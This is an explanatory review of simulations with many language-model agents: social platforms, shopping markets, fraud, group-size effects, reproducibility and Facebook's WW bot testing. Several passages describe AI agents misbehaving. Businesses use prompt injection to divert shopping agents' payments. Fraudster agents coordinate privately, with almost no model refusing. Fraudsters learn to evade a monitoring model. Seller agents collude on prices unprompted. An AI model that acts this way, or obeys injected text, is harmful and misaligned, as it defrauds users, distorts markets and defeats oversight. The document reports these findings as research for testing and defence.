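Breeden wrote in an April letter that firms had not adopted agentic AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". In June she said that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", Banking Exchange reported. By November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes its warning that such systems could amplify volatility and strain the supply of ready cash.

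The survey covers firms but not their customers, who can consult a chatbot without their bank knowing. Kohli cites a March 2026 poll of 938 American investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. They still make the final choice. But if many of them ask the same model whether to withdraw their savings, a bank could face something like the simulated run before any firm gives an agent control of its trades.

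## Simulated platforms and societies of language-model agents

The simulated bank runs had only 15 depositors each. Social networks and online marketplaces have thousands or millions of users, and simulating each one with a language model is expensive. Researchers have built simulations of this size by taking shortcuts, and each shortcut affects which failures the simulation can reveal.

### How a simulation reaches a million agents

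*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024), the simulator of Twitter/X and Reddit mentioned earlier, has run with a million agents. Its population consisted of 196 influential users based on real accounts and a million invented ordinary ones. In each step, which represents three minutes, the program chooses which agents are active, shows each of them some posts, and uses a language model to choose what the agent does next from 21 possible actions, such as posting, following someone or doing nothing.

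Most of the saving in computation comes from leaving agents idle. In the million-agent run, an ordinary user had a 1% chance of being active at each step and an influential user had a 10% chance. This produced about 600,000 activations over 60 steps, which took 24 A100 chips up to a week. If every agent had been active at every step, the same chips could have needed almost two years. An agent with a 1% chance per step has a 55% chance of never acting in 60 steps, so more than half of the million agents probably did nothing. The run also covered only three simulated hours.

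Simulating users as idle most of the time is realistic for people, who log in now and then, as long as they are active at the right times. When Yang and colleagues replaced each user's real daily pattern with constant activity, simulated posts spread less like real ones. But a company's agent may run all day, and a simulation that leaves it idle most of the time would slow any cascade it takes part in.

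No agent can read everything the others write, so a recommender picks a few posts for each. In the Twitter version, it ranks posts from accounts the agent follows by their likes. It chooses other posts by how well they match the agent's interests, how new they are and how many followers their authors have. The Reddit version scores a post with u likes and d dislikes, submitted at time t (in seconds, counted from a fixed date), as

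h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × t / 45,000

Among posts with more likes than dislikes, having ten times the net likes raises a post as much as being 12.5 hours newer. If dislikes outnumber likes, even by one, the time term turns negative and the post drops to the bottom of the list. A single early vote can decide whether other agents see a post.

The recommender may explain part of the gap between OASIS and reality. Yang and colleagues used OASIS to simulate 198 real cases of a post spreading among 100 to 700 users. The simulated posts reached about the right number of people but through shorter chains of reposts, and the typical error was around 30%. The researchers attribute these differences to their simplified recommender and thin user profiles.

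OASIS also sends many requests to the language model at once and spreads them over the available chips. According to *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), OASIS agents act synchronously at each step, so those active in the same step cannot properly react to one another until the next. The resulting three-minute delay does little harm when simulating a social network, but it would prevent the simulation of most of what happens in a stock market.

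The simulation also simplifies its agents. They all run on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the program draws each invented user's age, personality and profession independently, so it could create an 18-year-old judge.

AgentSociety (Jinghua Piao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a society of more than 10,000 agents, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025). Van Duijn and colleagues write that it reaches this scale with distributed model servers and stricter control of what agents do. This control keeps a large run manageable, but it may also prevent the unexpected behaviour that testers are looking for.

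The AgentTorch system has simulated the most people, 8.4 million, by asking a model once for each type of person.

### Buying and selling agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a smaller population in more detail. Its larger market has 100 agents that buy on behalf of customers and 300 that represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The smaller market has 33 customer agents and 99 business agents. Customer agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several small open models. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

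A customer's benefit is the value of the order minus the price paid. The value is twice the average price of the items, but it falls to zero if any item or amenity is missing. For a meal that costs $10 on average, a customer who pays $9 gains $11 if the restaurant has the outdoor seating they asked for, and loses $9 if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues compared the total benefit with the best possible result, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all the requirements.

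When the program gave each buying agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. When agents had to search for themselves, the larger commercial models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest menu without checking amenities. The small open models did much worse when they searched for themselves than when they received the best matches.

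Customers' total benefit fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poorly matched businesses clutter the agent's context and make a bad early offer more likely.

Every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time and in many cases almost never accepting the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, and even then it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If the competing offers were identical too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first, and the habit would do harm only when a better offer arrived later. In a real market it would still reward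 businesses for replying fast instead of improving their offers.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate buyers through their descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injection (text written to look like instructions to the agent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulator. The descriptions were fixed in advance, so businesses could not adjust them after failed attempts.

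These findings about shopping agents are useful, but testers could get most of them without simulating a market. A tester could measure the preference for first offers with one buying agent and three scripted replies, and comparing that result with the full simulation would show how much the other agents contribute. The simulated market is also closer to 100 small markets sharing one search engine than to a single market in which buyers compete, because the program generates three businesses around each customer's order and ensures that no customer's order is contained in another's.

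### Fraudsters with a private channel

OASIS originally gave agents no way to coordinate secretly, so *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* added shared channels and group memory. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) then added private messages and money transfers. Its benchmark has 28 fraud scenarios, such as lottery scams, fake investments and romance scams.

The main experiments had ten fraudsters and 100 honest users, all active at every step. The honest users ran on Qwen2.5-32B, and the fraudsters ran on each of 17 models or model settings in turn. The experiment shows how much coordination helps fraudsters, but not whether agents would start colluding unprompted, because the fraudsters' instructions told them that they belonged to a malicious group. With DeepSeek-R1, 41 of the 100 honest users lost money when fraudsters could share information privately, compared with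 17 when they could not. Almost no model refused to take part.

Simulating a whole platform can reveal differences between models that tests of single conversations would miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were about equally persuasive in private, succeeding in 64% and 60% of their conversations, but Claude's group defrauded 17 users and DeepSeek's defrauded 41. DeepSeek's fraudsters commented far more in public, which kept their posts fresh in the recommender, and they supported each other's posts. DeepSeek-R1's success rate also depended on conversation length. It was 11% when conversations were limited to five rounds and 60% when they could run to 40.

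These results also cast doubt on using small models to save money. Fraudsters running on small Llama and Qwen models defrauded 2 to 6 users, so a platform simulated with them would look safe. The model used for the victims matters just as much. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11 users when the victims ran on Qwen2.5-32B but only one when the victims also ran on DeepSeek-V3. Neither number measures how many real people would fall for the same messages.

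Ren and colleagues tried three defences against DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters:

| Defence | Users defrauded, of 100 | Success rate of private conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 46% |
| Warning labels on posts and in chats | 10 | 50% |
| A monitoring model bans suspicious accounts | 3 | 7% |
| All honest agents warn one another | 2 | 13% |

The benefit of warning labels is uncertain. The number of victims fell from 15 to 10 with labels, but that difference is smaller than the variation in the same undefended setup, which produced 11, 12, 15 and 18 victims across the paper's comparisons. Bans and mutual warnings had effects much larger than this variation.

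When the remaining fraudsters could learn from each ban, the monitor's detection rate fell from about 90% to 75%. It banned no honest users, including in a set of ten runs. But an error rate of 0.3% could still produce no mistakes among 1,000 users, and it would mean 3,000 wrongful bans on a platform with a million honest users.

### Sellers, queues and hand-offs

Groups of as few as three agents can fail in ways that a single agent cannot. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) presents small simulations of 15 such risks.

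In one simulation, three sellers with identical goods that cost them 10 each set a price for ten rounds, and the cheapest wins the sale. They can message each other, but their instructions don't mention cooperation. Competition should push the price towards 10. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions also recommended long-term thinking, and three of five when they also gave the sellers a patient personality. The first result shows that sellers can collude without being told to. Five runs of each version are too few to show that personality matters, since the difference between none and three could easily be chance.

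In another simulation, three agents share one GPU, and each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. GPU time costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each agent starts with $180 and earns $500 after its first stage. An agent that finishes a stage can move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent moved another agent forward, but never the second in line. When the move was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other finish their jobs, while the second could not finish its own. Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation.

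But the ordinary queue would have finished no jobs, while the alliance finished two, the most that 20 cheap hours allow. In the queue, all three agents would complete their first stage in 18 hours, leaving two cheap hours, and none could then afford a second stage, which costs $600 at the higher price. Charging $80 for the move weakened the alliance, and only the first agent finished. Whether the alliance counts as a failure depends on whether the owner of the GPU cares more about equal access or finished work. The tests covered a free move and a paid one, and a third version without the move would have shown the queue's result directly.

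Huang and colleagues also study hand-offs, in which each agent sees only what the previous one passed on. A message can change meaning along the way, or an agent can distort it for its own benefit. In their experiments, when one agent was presented as an authority, later agents consistently dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of the authority's plan. Teams did worst with moderately vague instructions. They did better with clear instructions, which they followed, and with very vague ones, which left them free to adapt.

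### What larger groups add

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied group size while keeping everything else the same. Their agents repeatedly meet in random pairs, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five meetings. The researchers tested 11 pairs of socially loaded words with QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, using one model per group. They also measured each model's preference before any meeting, a single-agent control that most of the other experiments lack.

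To make large groups affordable, the researchers replaced live model calls with a table. Each meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can be in only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. For each state, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word, and agents then chose words at random according to these probabilities. The results closely matched those of live calls. This shortcut works only when researchers can list every situation an agent might face.

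At 24 agents, with 1,000 runs per setting, groups sometimes exaggerated the preference of a single agent, sometimes developed one that the single agent lacked, and sometimes reversed it. Llama alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". GPT-4o alone was neutral between "White" and "African". Its groups chose "African" more often as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
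| --- | --- |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can settle the outcome. In a large group, luck averages out and a slight tilt in how agents respond to their memories decides every run. Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting one with memory j. These shares stop changing when all agents agree on either word. In most cases, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or both states are stable but the group's starting point leads to the favoured one.

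The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A tester who ran five groups of three GPT-4o agents would have nearly a one in three chance of seeing most of the groups settle on "White", which no group of 1,000 did. "Misalignment" here means only that a group departs from its members' preference, and choosing between two words is very different from making a business decision. Group size still mattered in a version where agents also gave reasons for their choices, but whether groups in that version still reverse their members' preferences needs further testing.

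Other studies found that group size mattered less. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow a majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500, using Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own bias weakened. Results from groups of 50 were therefore a reasonable guide to groups of 500.

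Ren and colleagues increased their fraud simulation tenfold, to 100 fraudsters and 1,000 honest users. Halfway through, the larger population had a smaller share of victims (7% against 13%), but by the end the shares were close (17% and 18%). A larger population may therefore need a longer test. Keeping ten fraudsters and raising the number of honest users from 100 to 500 cut the number of victims from 12 (12%) to seven (1.4%).

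OASIS offers the main evidence for an effect that appears only with thousands of agents. Yang and colleagues gave some false posts an early dislike and found that this led to more critical comments among 10,000 agents but not among 100. They interpret this as herd behaviour that emerges with scale. But 100 agents also write fewer comments, so random variation could have hidden a real effect. Many repeated runs with 100 agents would show which explanation is right.

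In the million-agent run, the false version of a news story led to more related posts than the true version in all four pairs tested. Yang and colleagues did not run the same stories with a smaller population, so the result does not show that a million agents were needed. The clearest changes with population size in these experiments occurred between one agent and a few thousand, and the strongest evidence for them comes from a game with two words.

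## Whether simulation results can be repeated

Many of the results so far come from a few runs on language models that their providers may have changed since. Three separate checks can show whether someone else could repeat them. An exact repeat reruns the same simulation and should produce identical output. A fresh run keeps the settings but makes new random draws, and should usually lead to the same conclusion. A robustness check changes details that should not matter to the claim, such as the layout of a prompt, and the conclusion should still hold.

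| Check | What can break it | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact repeat | Random sampling, rounding, the order in which agents' replies arrive, updated or retired models | Stored replies, fixed random seeds, saved copies of open models |
| Fresh run | Small chance events that grow as agents interact | More runs |
| Robustness check | Prompt wording and layout, agent order, network layout, choice of model | Sensitivity analysis |

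A simulation can pass all three checks and still be wrong about the real system.

### Why the same run can come out differently

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program uses these probabilities to draw one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the program always take the most probable word. Even then, hosted models sometimes return different outputs for the same request.

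Differences between answers start with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds up to 1.01. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user cannot choose which batch a request joins. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers varying server load the main reason answers differ. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) avoided this problem by sending requests one at a time, but answers could still differ depending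 on whether the server reused stored work from an earlier prompt.

Such differences change a word only when two candidates are almost tied. But in a simulation, that word enters other agents' prompts, and the two runs diverge from there. If the agents' requests run in parallel, their replies may also arrive in a different order each time.

Providers can change the model without announcing it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and it supplies a "system fingerprint" that helps users track such changes. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and found that none had recorded the fingerprint.

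In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) compared agents that talked to one another with agents that did not. They disclose that the two groups for DeepSeek, one of their six models, ran under different model names, and that nobody had recorded the exact versions. Any difference between those groups could come from the model instead of the conversation.

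One test request isn't enough to detect an unannounced update to a hosted model, because the probabilities the model returns fluctuate even when it hasn't changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a statistical test to decide whether two sets of returned probabilities come from the same distribution. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model, but nobody outside the company can run a hosted model once the provider retires it.

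### An economy that anyone can replay

Storing every reply avoids several of these problems. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, ran small economies of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, using 43,074 model calls that cost $138.76 in total. Qian preregistered the work, publishing the predictions, pass marks and analysis rules before the runs they governed.

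In one experiment, agents received private clues about three coin flips and bet against one another. In theory, the difference between two agents' growth in wealth should equal the difference in how much information their clues give them. The largest error was 0.046 nats (a unit of information in which one coin flip is 0.69), just inside the preregistered limit of 0.05. The prediction that two agents with identical clues would end up equally rich failed. They did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score, because a single unlucky bet could permanently ruin an agent.

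In another experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position gave a bonus for behaving as the designer wanted, and a distant one gave a competing reward. When the bonus was larger than the highest competing reward, every agent chose the intended position in all 24 runs. When the bonus was 6 and the competing reward 8.4, seven of eight runs with identical settings ended at or near the position with the competing reward, and one ended almost exactly at the intended position.

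The preregistered rules also revealed a fault. In the first attempt at the betting market, the program could read only 36% of the replies. It replaced the others with evenly spread bets, and these produced the pattern of winners and losers. Qian fixed the program and ran the market again. Similar faults could go unnoticed elsewhere. Downes and colleagues found that 25 of the 27 papers where the question applied did not report the rate of unreadable replies.

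Anyone can now recompute Qian's results from the stored material at no cost and read each reply. This checks the analysis, but it reuses the same replies, so it cannot show whether Opus 4.8 would behave the same way with new random draws, after an update or under a reworded prompt. A fresh experiment would cost about $139 and would need Opus 4.8 to still be available. Qian tested only Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, so the results may not apply to other agents.

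*RISKLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit in which one configuration file sets the agents, the task, who can message whom, who speaks when, the model settings and the number of runs. Another researcher can start the same experiment from that file, but it may end differently. In one demonstration, an analyst, a planner and a trader received bad news over four rounds. The same scenario was run three times. The team never sold in one run, sold in the last round in another, and sold in the second round in the third. Three other scenarios each gave the same result in all three runs. The file also may not specify the exact version of the model. One example in the paper gives only "gpt-4o", a label that OpenAI can point to a newer version.

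### How many runs are enough

Suppose a simulated market has survived every run so far. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%. The costs below assume runs like those in Qian's position experiment, where 20 agents acted for 18 rounds. At the average price per call, one run costs about $1.16.

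| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | $12 |
| 100 | 3% | $120 |
| 300 | 1% | $350 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $3,500 |

If one run in a hundred fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7%. This bound applies only to the scenario the tester ran. For very rare failures, steering the simulation towards them takes less compute than adding more runs.

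In this formula, n is the number of runs, not agents. Ten runs of a market with 1,000 agents provide ten observations of whether the market collapses. A tester who set n to 10,000, the total number of agents, would report an upper bound of 0.03% instead of the correct 26%.

Zheng and colleagues studied whether conversation changes supposedly interchangeable agents. Eight copies of Qwen3-122B discussed a budget in pairs for 30 rounds and filled in a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that received the same briefing but had no discussion. Copies that wrote the same amount of text alone shifted about three-quarters as much, and the remaining difference could be chance. The evidence that conversation itself changes the agents is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. There is still reason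 to count runs rather than agents, because agents that answer one another's messages share a history and are not separate observations.

If every run uses the same 1,000 invented customers, more runs will not show what a different set of customers would do.

Comparing two designs often takes more runs than researchers make. In one experiment by Downes and colleagues, 7 of 20 runs had a particular outcome, which is compatible with a true rate from 18% to 57%. A tester would need nearly 100 runs of each design to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 35% from one of 55%.

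### Varying one input or several

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly a result depends on each of the modeller's choices. The simplest version, one-at-a-time variation, changes a single input and keeps the others at their usual values. The sell-off with 1,000 agents and a 1% shock shows what it can miss:

| Highest threshold | Effect of one sale | Final fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.010% | 2% |
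| 12% | 0.010% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.015% | 4% |
| 12% | 0.015% | 16% |

A tester who varies one input at a time stops after three rows. Narrower thresholds add 4 points to the fall and a stronger effect of each sale adds 2, so the tester would expect a fall of 8% with both changes. The actual fall is 16%, because the feedback factor is 0.83 or 0.75 with one change and 1.25 with both. A tester checking whether the market ever falls by more than 10% would find no such fall in the first three rows.

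Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, come from varying all the inputs together and dividing the variance of the result among them. The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result and Xᵢ is the input. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ is held at one value while everything else varies. The index is the share of the variance in Y that Xᵢ explains on its own.

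If the four rows are equally likely, the average fall is 7% and its variance is 29. The average is 3% with wide thresholds and 11% with narrow ones. Those two averages have a variance of 16, so the index for thresholds is 16/29, or 0.55. The index for the effect of a sale is 9/29, or 0.31. The remaining 0.14 is the interaction, the variation that comes only from combining the two inputs. If the output is instead whether the fall exceeds 10%, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance.

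The standard method of estimating these indices needs N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, with N often around 1,000, so ten inputs would take 12,000 runs. A rule-based model that finishes a run in a tenth of a second would complete them in 20 minutes. If the runs were like those in Qian's position experiment, they would need 4.3 million language model calls and cost about $14,000. If 100 agents each acted 100 times per run, each run would make 10,000 calls, and all 12,000 runs would cost nearly $390,000 at the same price per call.

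Several methods need fewer runs. A fractional factorial design gives each input two values and runs a selected subset of the combinations. For six inputs, 32 of the 64 combinations are enough to estimate the effect of every input and every pair, provided that interactions among four or more inputs are negligible. Morris screening changes one input at a time from each of 10 or 20 starting points, which takes 110 or 220 runs for ten inputs. An input whose effect differs widely between starting points probably interacts with others.

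Modellers can also fit a fast statistical model to a few hundred runs and compute the indices from that, but it may smooth over a sudden collapse, which is what a safety tester most needs to find. The table of agents' responses that Flint and colleagues built for their word-matching game serves a similar purpose, since runs cost almost nothing once the table exists. Switching to a smaller language model also saves money, but its sensitivities may differ from those of the model being studied.

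### When researchers changed the details

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried such changes in two simulations of their own, running each version 30 times (*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*). Their results show how fragile such simulations can be, but they did not rerun published studies and so cannot tell us which earlier findings were wrong.

In one simulation, two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent's instructions described it as a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. When these instructions were a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The same change shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash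 and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while the layout of the agents' memory made little difference.

The same group's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), shows that interaction between agents can magnify such an effect. The switch to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules and by 75 points against another GPT-5.2 agent. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it for DeepSeek, so testing one agent against fixed-rule opponents can understate or overstate the effect.

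The other simulation placed 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation in a social network. Slightly increasing the number of initial links between like-minded agents raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. Ye and colleagues do not count this as fragility because network layout, unlike prompt format, is part of what a claim about echo chambers describes. A researcher who finds such an effect should limit the claim to networks with that kind of layout.

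Some of the group's own results did not repeat. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised a measure of clustering by 0.030, and changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the follow-up, the feed-size effect was only 0.001, and the activity effect was clearly significant. The follow-up used different statistical tests, but changing the test cannot shrink a difference between averages, so chance or a change in the set-up must also have contributed.

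Two other groups did return to published experiments. Downes and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the original models to rebuild a version of the word-matching game in which 24 agents settle on one of two letters. In their baseline, 35% of runs settled on one particular letter. Six variants, such as a different memory format, gave 30 to 55%, which is within the noise. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When they addressed the model as the player, all 20 runs settled on the same letter, about three times faster. The original paper does mention the observer's role, so its finding stands, but a researcher who overlooked that detail would have reported a different phenomenon. Downes and colleagues changed one choice at a time, so they did not test whether the choices interact.

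For *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), researchers reran five published experiments after removing leading instructions or information that gave the purpose away.

| Experiment | Change | Original design | Revised design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believe it | 33% believe it |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents infer relationships from conversation | 61% of groups reach a "balanced" state | 34% do |
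| Message passed along a chain | No instruction to be accurate | Meaning drifts slowly | Meaning drifts faster |
| Following the majority | Others' opinions emerge in discussion, not as a count | Agents often switch answers | They switch less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents talk instead of seeing friend counts | A few agents become very popular | The same |

A prompt's content also affects the results, not only its formatting. The fake-news result came largely from the prompt, because an agent told to be biased will show bias. When the researchers reworded the prompts for the fake-news and network experiments without changing their meaning, their conclusions held. But changing a prompt from a paragraph to a list can overturn a result, and nobody can yet predict whether a given change will do so without trying it.

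A company testing its own agent should keep that agent's prompt exactly as written and vary the prompts of the simulated customers and competitors.

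## Bots running on a platform's own production code

Researchers who simulate a social network usually have to write a simplified copy of it, and mistakes in the copy distort what the simulated users do. The company that owns the network can avoid this by running simulated users on its real code. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, described how Facebook (now Meta) does this. They define a web-enabled simulation as one in which bots imitate a community of users on a platform's real infrastructure while being kept apart from its real users. When a bot sends a friend request, the same back-end code runs as when a person sends one.

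The method is meant to catch faults that appear only when users interact. A conventional test follows one user through the system and avoids contact between test accounts, because contact makes results less predictable. It could therefore miss a software change that leaves every feature working but reduces the number of messages people send. Ahlgren and colleagues call these faults social bugs. They estimate that social bugs made up as much as 25% of Facebook's most damaging faults, and that an automatic check could recognise at least 10% of those. Multiplying the two figures gives about one in 40 of the most damaging faults.

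### How WW works

Facebook named its system WW to suggest a smaller version of the World Wide Web. Each bot controls a test account and calls the company's internal software libraries directly, without tapping buttons or loading pages. This saves computing time but leaves the app's screens untested.

A layer called the mechanism connects the bots to the platform and determines what each bot can do and see. Engineers can change this layer without changing the platform's code. For example, they can test a stricter privacy setting by withholding some actions from the bots and observing how the bots respond.

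A script creates the accounts and the connections between them. The program then repeatedly advances a virtual clock, lets the next bot act and records the result until the run reaches its objective. Some bots follow fixed rules, while others learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning, as the Q-learning investors did. The virtual clock can run faster than real time, but only as fast as the real code allows. Bots that act too quickly can also cause timing faults that normal use would not.

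### A limit on scammers, from start to finish

Facebook has kept the details of its work on scams secret, but Ahlgren and colleagues outline the method. Scammer bots earn a reward for finding suitable targets, which are bots that follow rules. Each scammer bot is tested with its own version of a proposed restriction, so many versions can be compared in parallel. A search program then looks for the versions that hinder scammers most while barely affecting ordinary users. The chosen restriction could hide likely victims from scammers without identifying any scammers.

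As an example with invented numbers, suppose the engineers are considering a daily limit on messages to strangers. A scammer bot can take 100 actions a day. It can message strangers at random, using one action each, and 1 in 50 will fall for the scam. Or it can spend ten actions choosing and messaging each person, and 1 in 10 will.

| Daily limit on messages to strangers | Victims per day, messaging blindly | Victims per day, choosing carefully |
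| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Without a limit, the bots learn to message blindly. If the engineers then freeze the bots' behaviour and impose a limit of 20, scams seem to fall by 80%. If the bots can keep learning, they start to choose carefully whom to message, and scams fall by only half. A limit of 5 cuts scams by three-quarters but also blocks more ordinary people, such as someone organising a street party. Ahlgren and colleagues want the restrictions and the scammers to adapt to each other in this way, which they list as an open research problem.

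The search produces a recommendation, and a developer decides whether to change the real platform. Facebook (2020) likewise said that engineers compare protections in WW before releasing one to the public, and that the project was still research-only.

### Real code and imitation people

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, how much of the real platform a simulation uses, from end-user realism, how much the bots behave like people. WW is high in platform realism. A platform's owner can use its real recommender, whereas the developers of OASIS had to simplify theirs. Using the real code also keeps the simulation up to date with the platform. Facebook's developers were making more than 100,000 code changes a week, so a separate copy would soon have been out of date.

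Simulating end users realistically is much harder, and running the real code does not correct wrong assumptions about how they behave. In the scam example, the engineers invented the rule that 1 in 10 carefully chosen people fall for the message. If the true figure is 1 in 4, scammers who send ten messages a day to carefully chosen people find 2.5 victims a day. They would choose carefully even without a limit, so a limit of 20 messages a day would change nothing.

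How realistic the bots must be depends on the purpose. Mark Harman, one of the engineers, told reporters that the bots only need to share the "high-level statistical properties" of real users, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI simulation tool it built* (2020). In the same article, Mike Cook, an outside researcher, compared the problem to evaluating games designed by AI, where testers must accept that they cannot model human behaviour. He still considered bots that roam a copy of the network and press buttons a great way to find bugs. Ahlgren and colleagues found that bots regularly messaging one another were enough to reveal some social bugs in Messenger, but they accept that simulating scams requires both the scammers and the victims to behave fairly realistically.

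### Testing a simulation with no known right answer

WW is itself a large program that can contain bugs, and nobody can list its correct outputs in advance. Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* that engineers who could predict the real behaviour accurately would not need a simulation.

Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking how the outputs of different runs should relate to each other. In the earlier sell-off, with a 1% shock and thresholds spread over 0 to 20%, doubling the number of agents and halving the effect of each sale should leave the final fall unchanged, whatever its size. If a bug makes the program skip every second agent in larger runs, the first run ends 2% down and the second about 1.3% down, and the mismatch exposes the bug. But metamorphic testing can miss errors that affect all the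 runs alike. If the program halves the effect of every sale by mistake, both runs end about 1.3% down and the test passes.

A relation for the scam example might be that a stricter limit never produces more victims. This is less certain than the arithmetic of the sell-off, because a stricter limit could push scammers towards a method they would not otherwise have discovered. When such a test fails, engineers must work out whether they have found a bug or learned something about how scammers respond.

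*Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) describes MIA, a tool that applies the method to WW. MIA had more than 40 metamorphic tests and could run a useful subset within 20 minutes, fast enough to comment on a code change during review. About half of the tests were flaky when run online, meaning that they could both pass and fail on the same code, but none were flaky in an offline mode. The offline mode makes a failed test much easier to interpret, though it probably misses some of the live system's behaviour.

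Writing the relations still takes expertise, but language models may help. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) presents a group of language-model agents that read an industrial simulation's specification and propose relations to test.

Tuli and colleagues used the platform's past responses to complaints as the expected results. Their tool, ALPACAS, starts from a record of a real user's complaint, which contains the date, the type of content, the complaint's labels, the reviewer's decision and the action that followed. One bot posts content of that type, another reports it, and a third acts as the reviewer and gives the recorded decision. The test passes if the platform then takes the recorded action, such as deleting a video.

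| Stage | Number of tests | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First candidates, from 3 million records | 2,464 | 30.7% |
| Candidates selected for further runs | 42 | 99.71% |
| Tests in permanent use | 39 | 99.84% |

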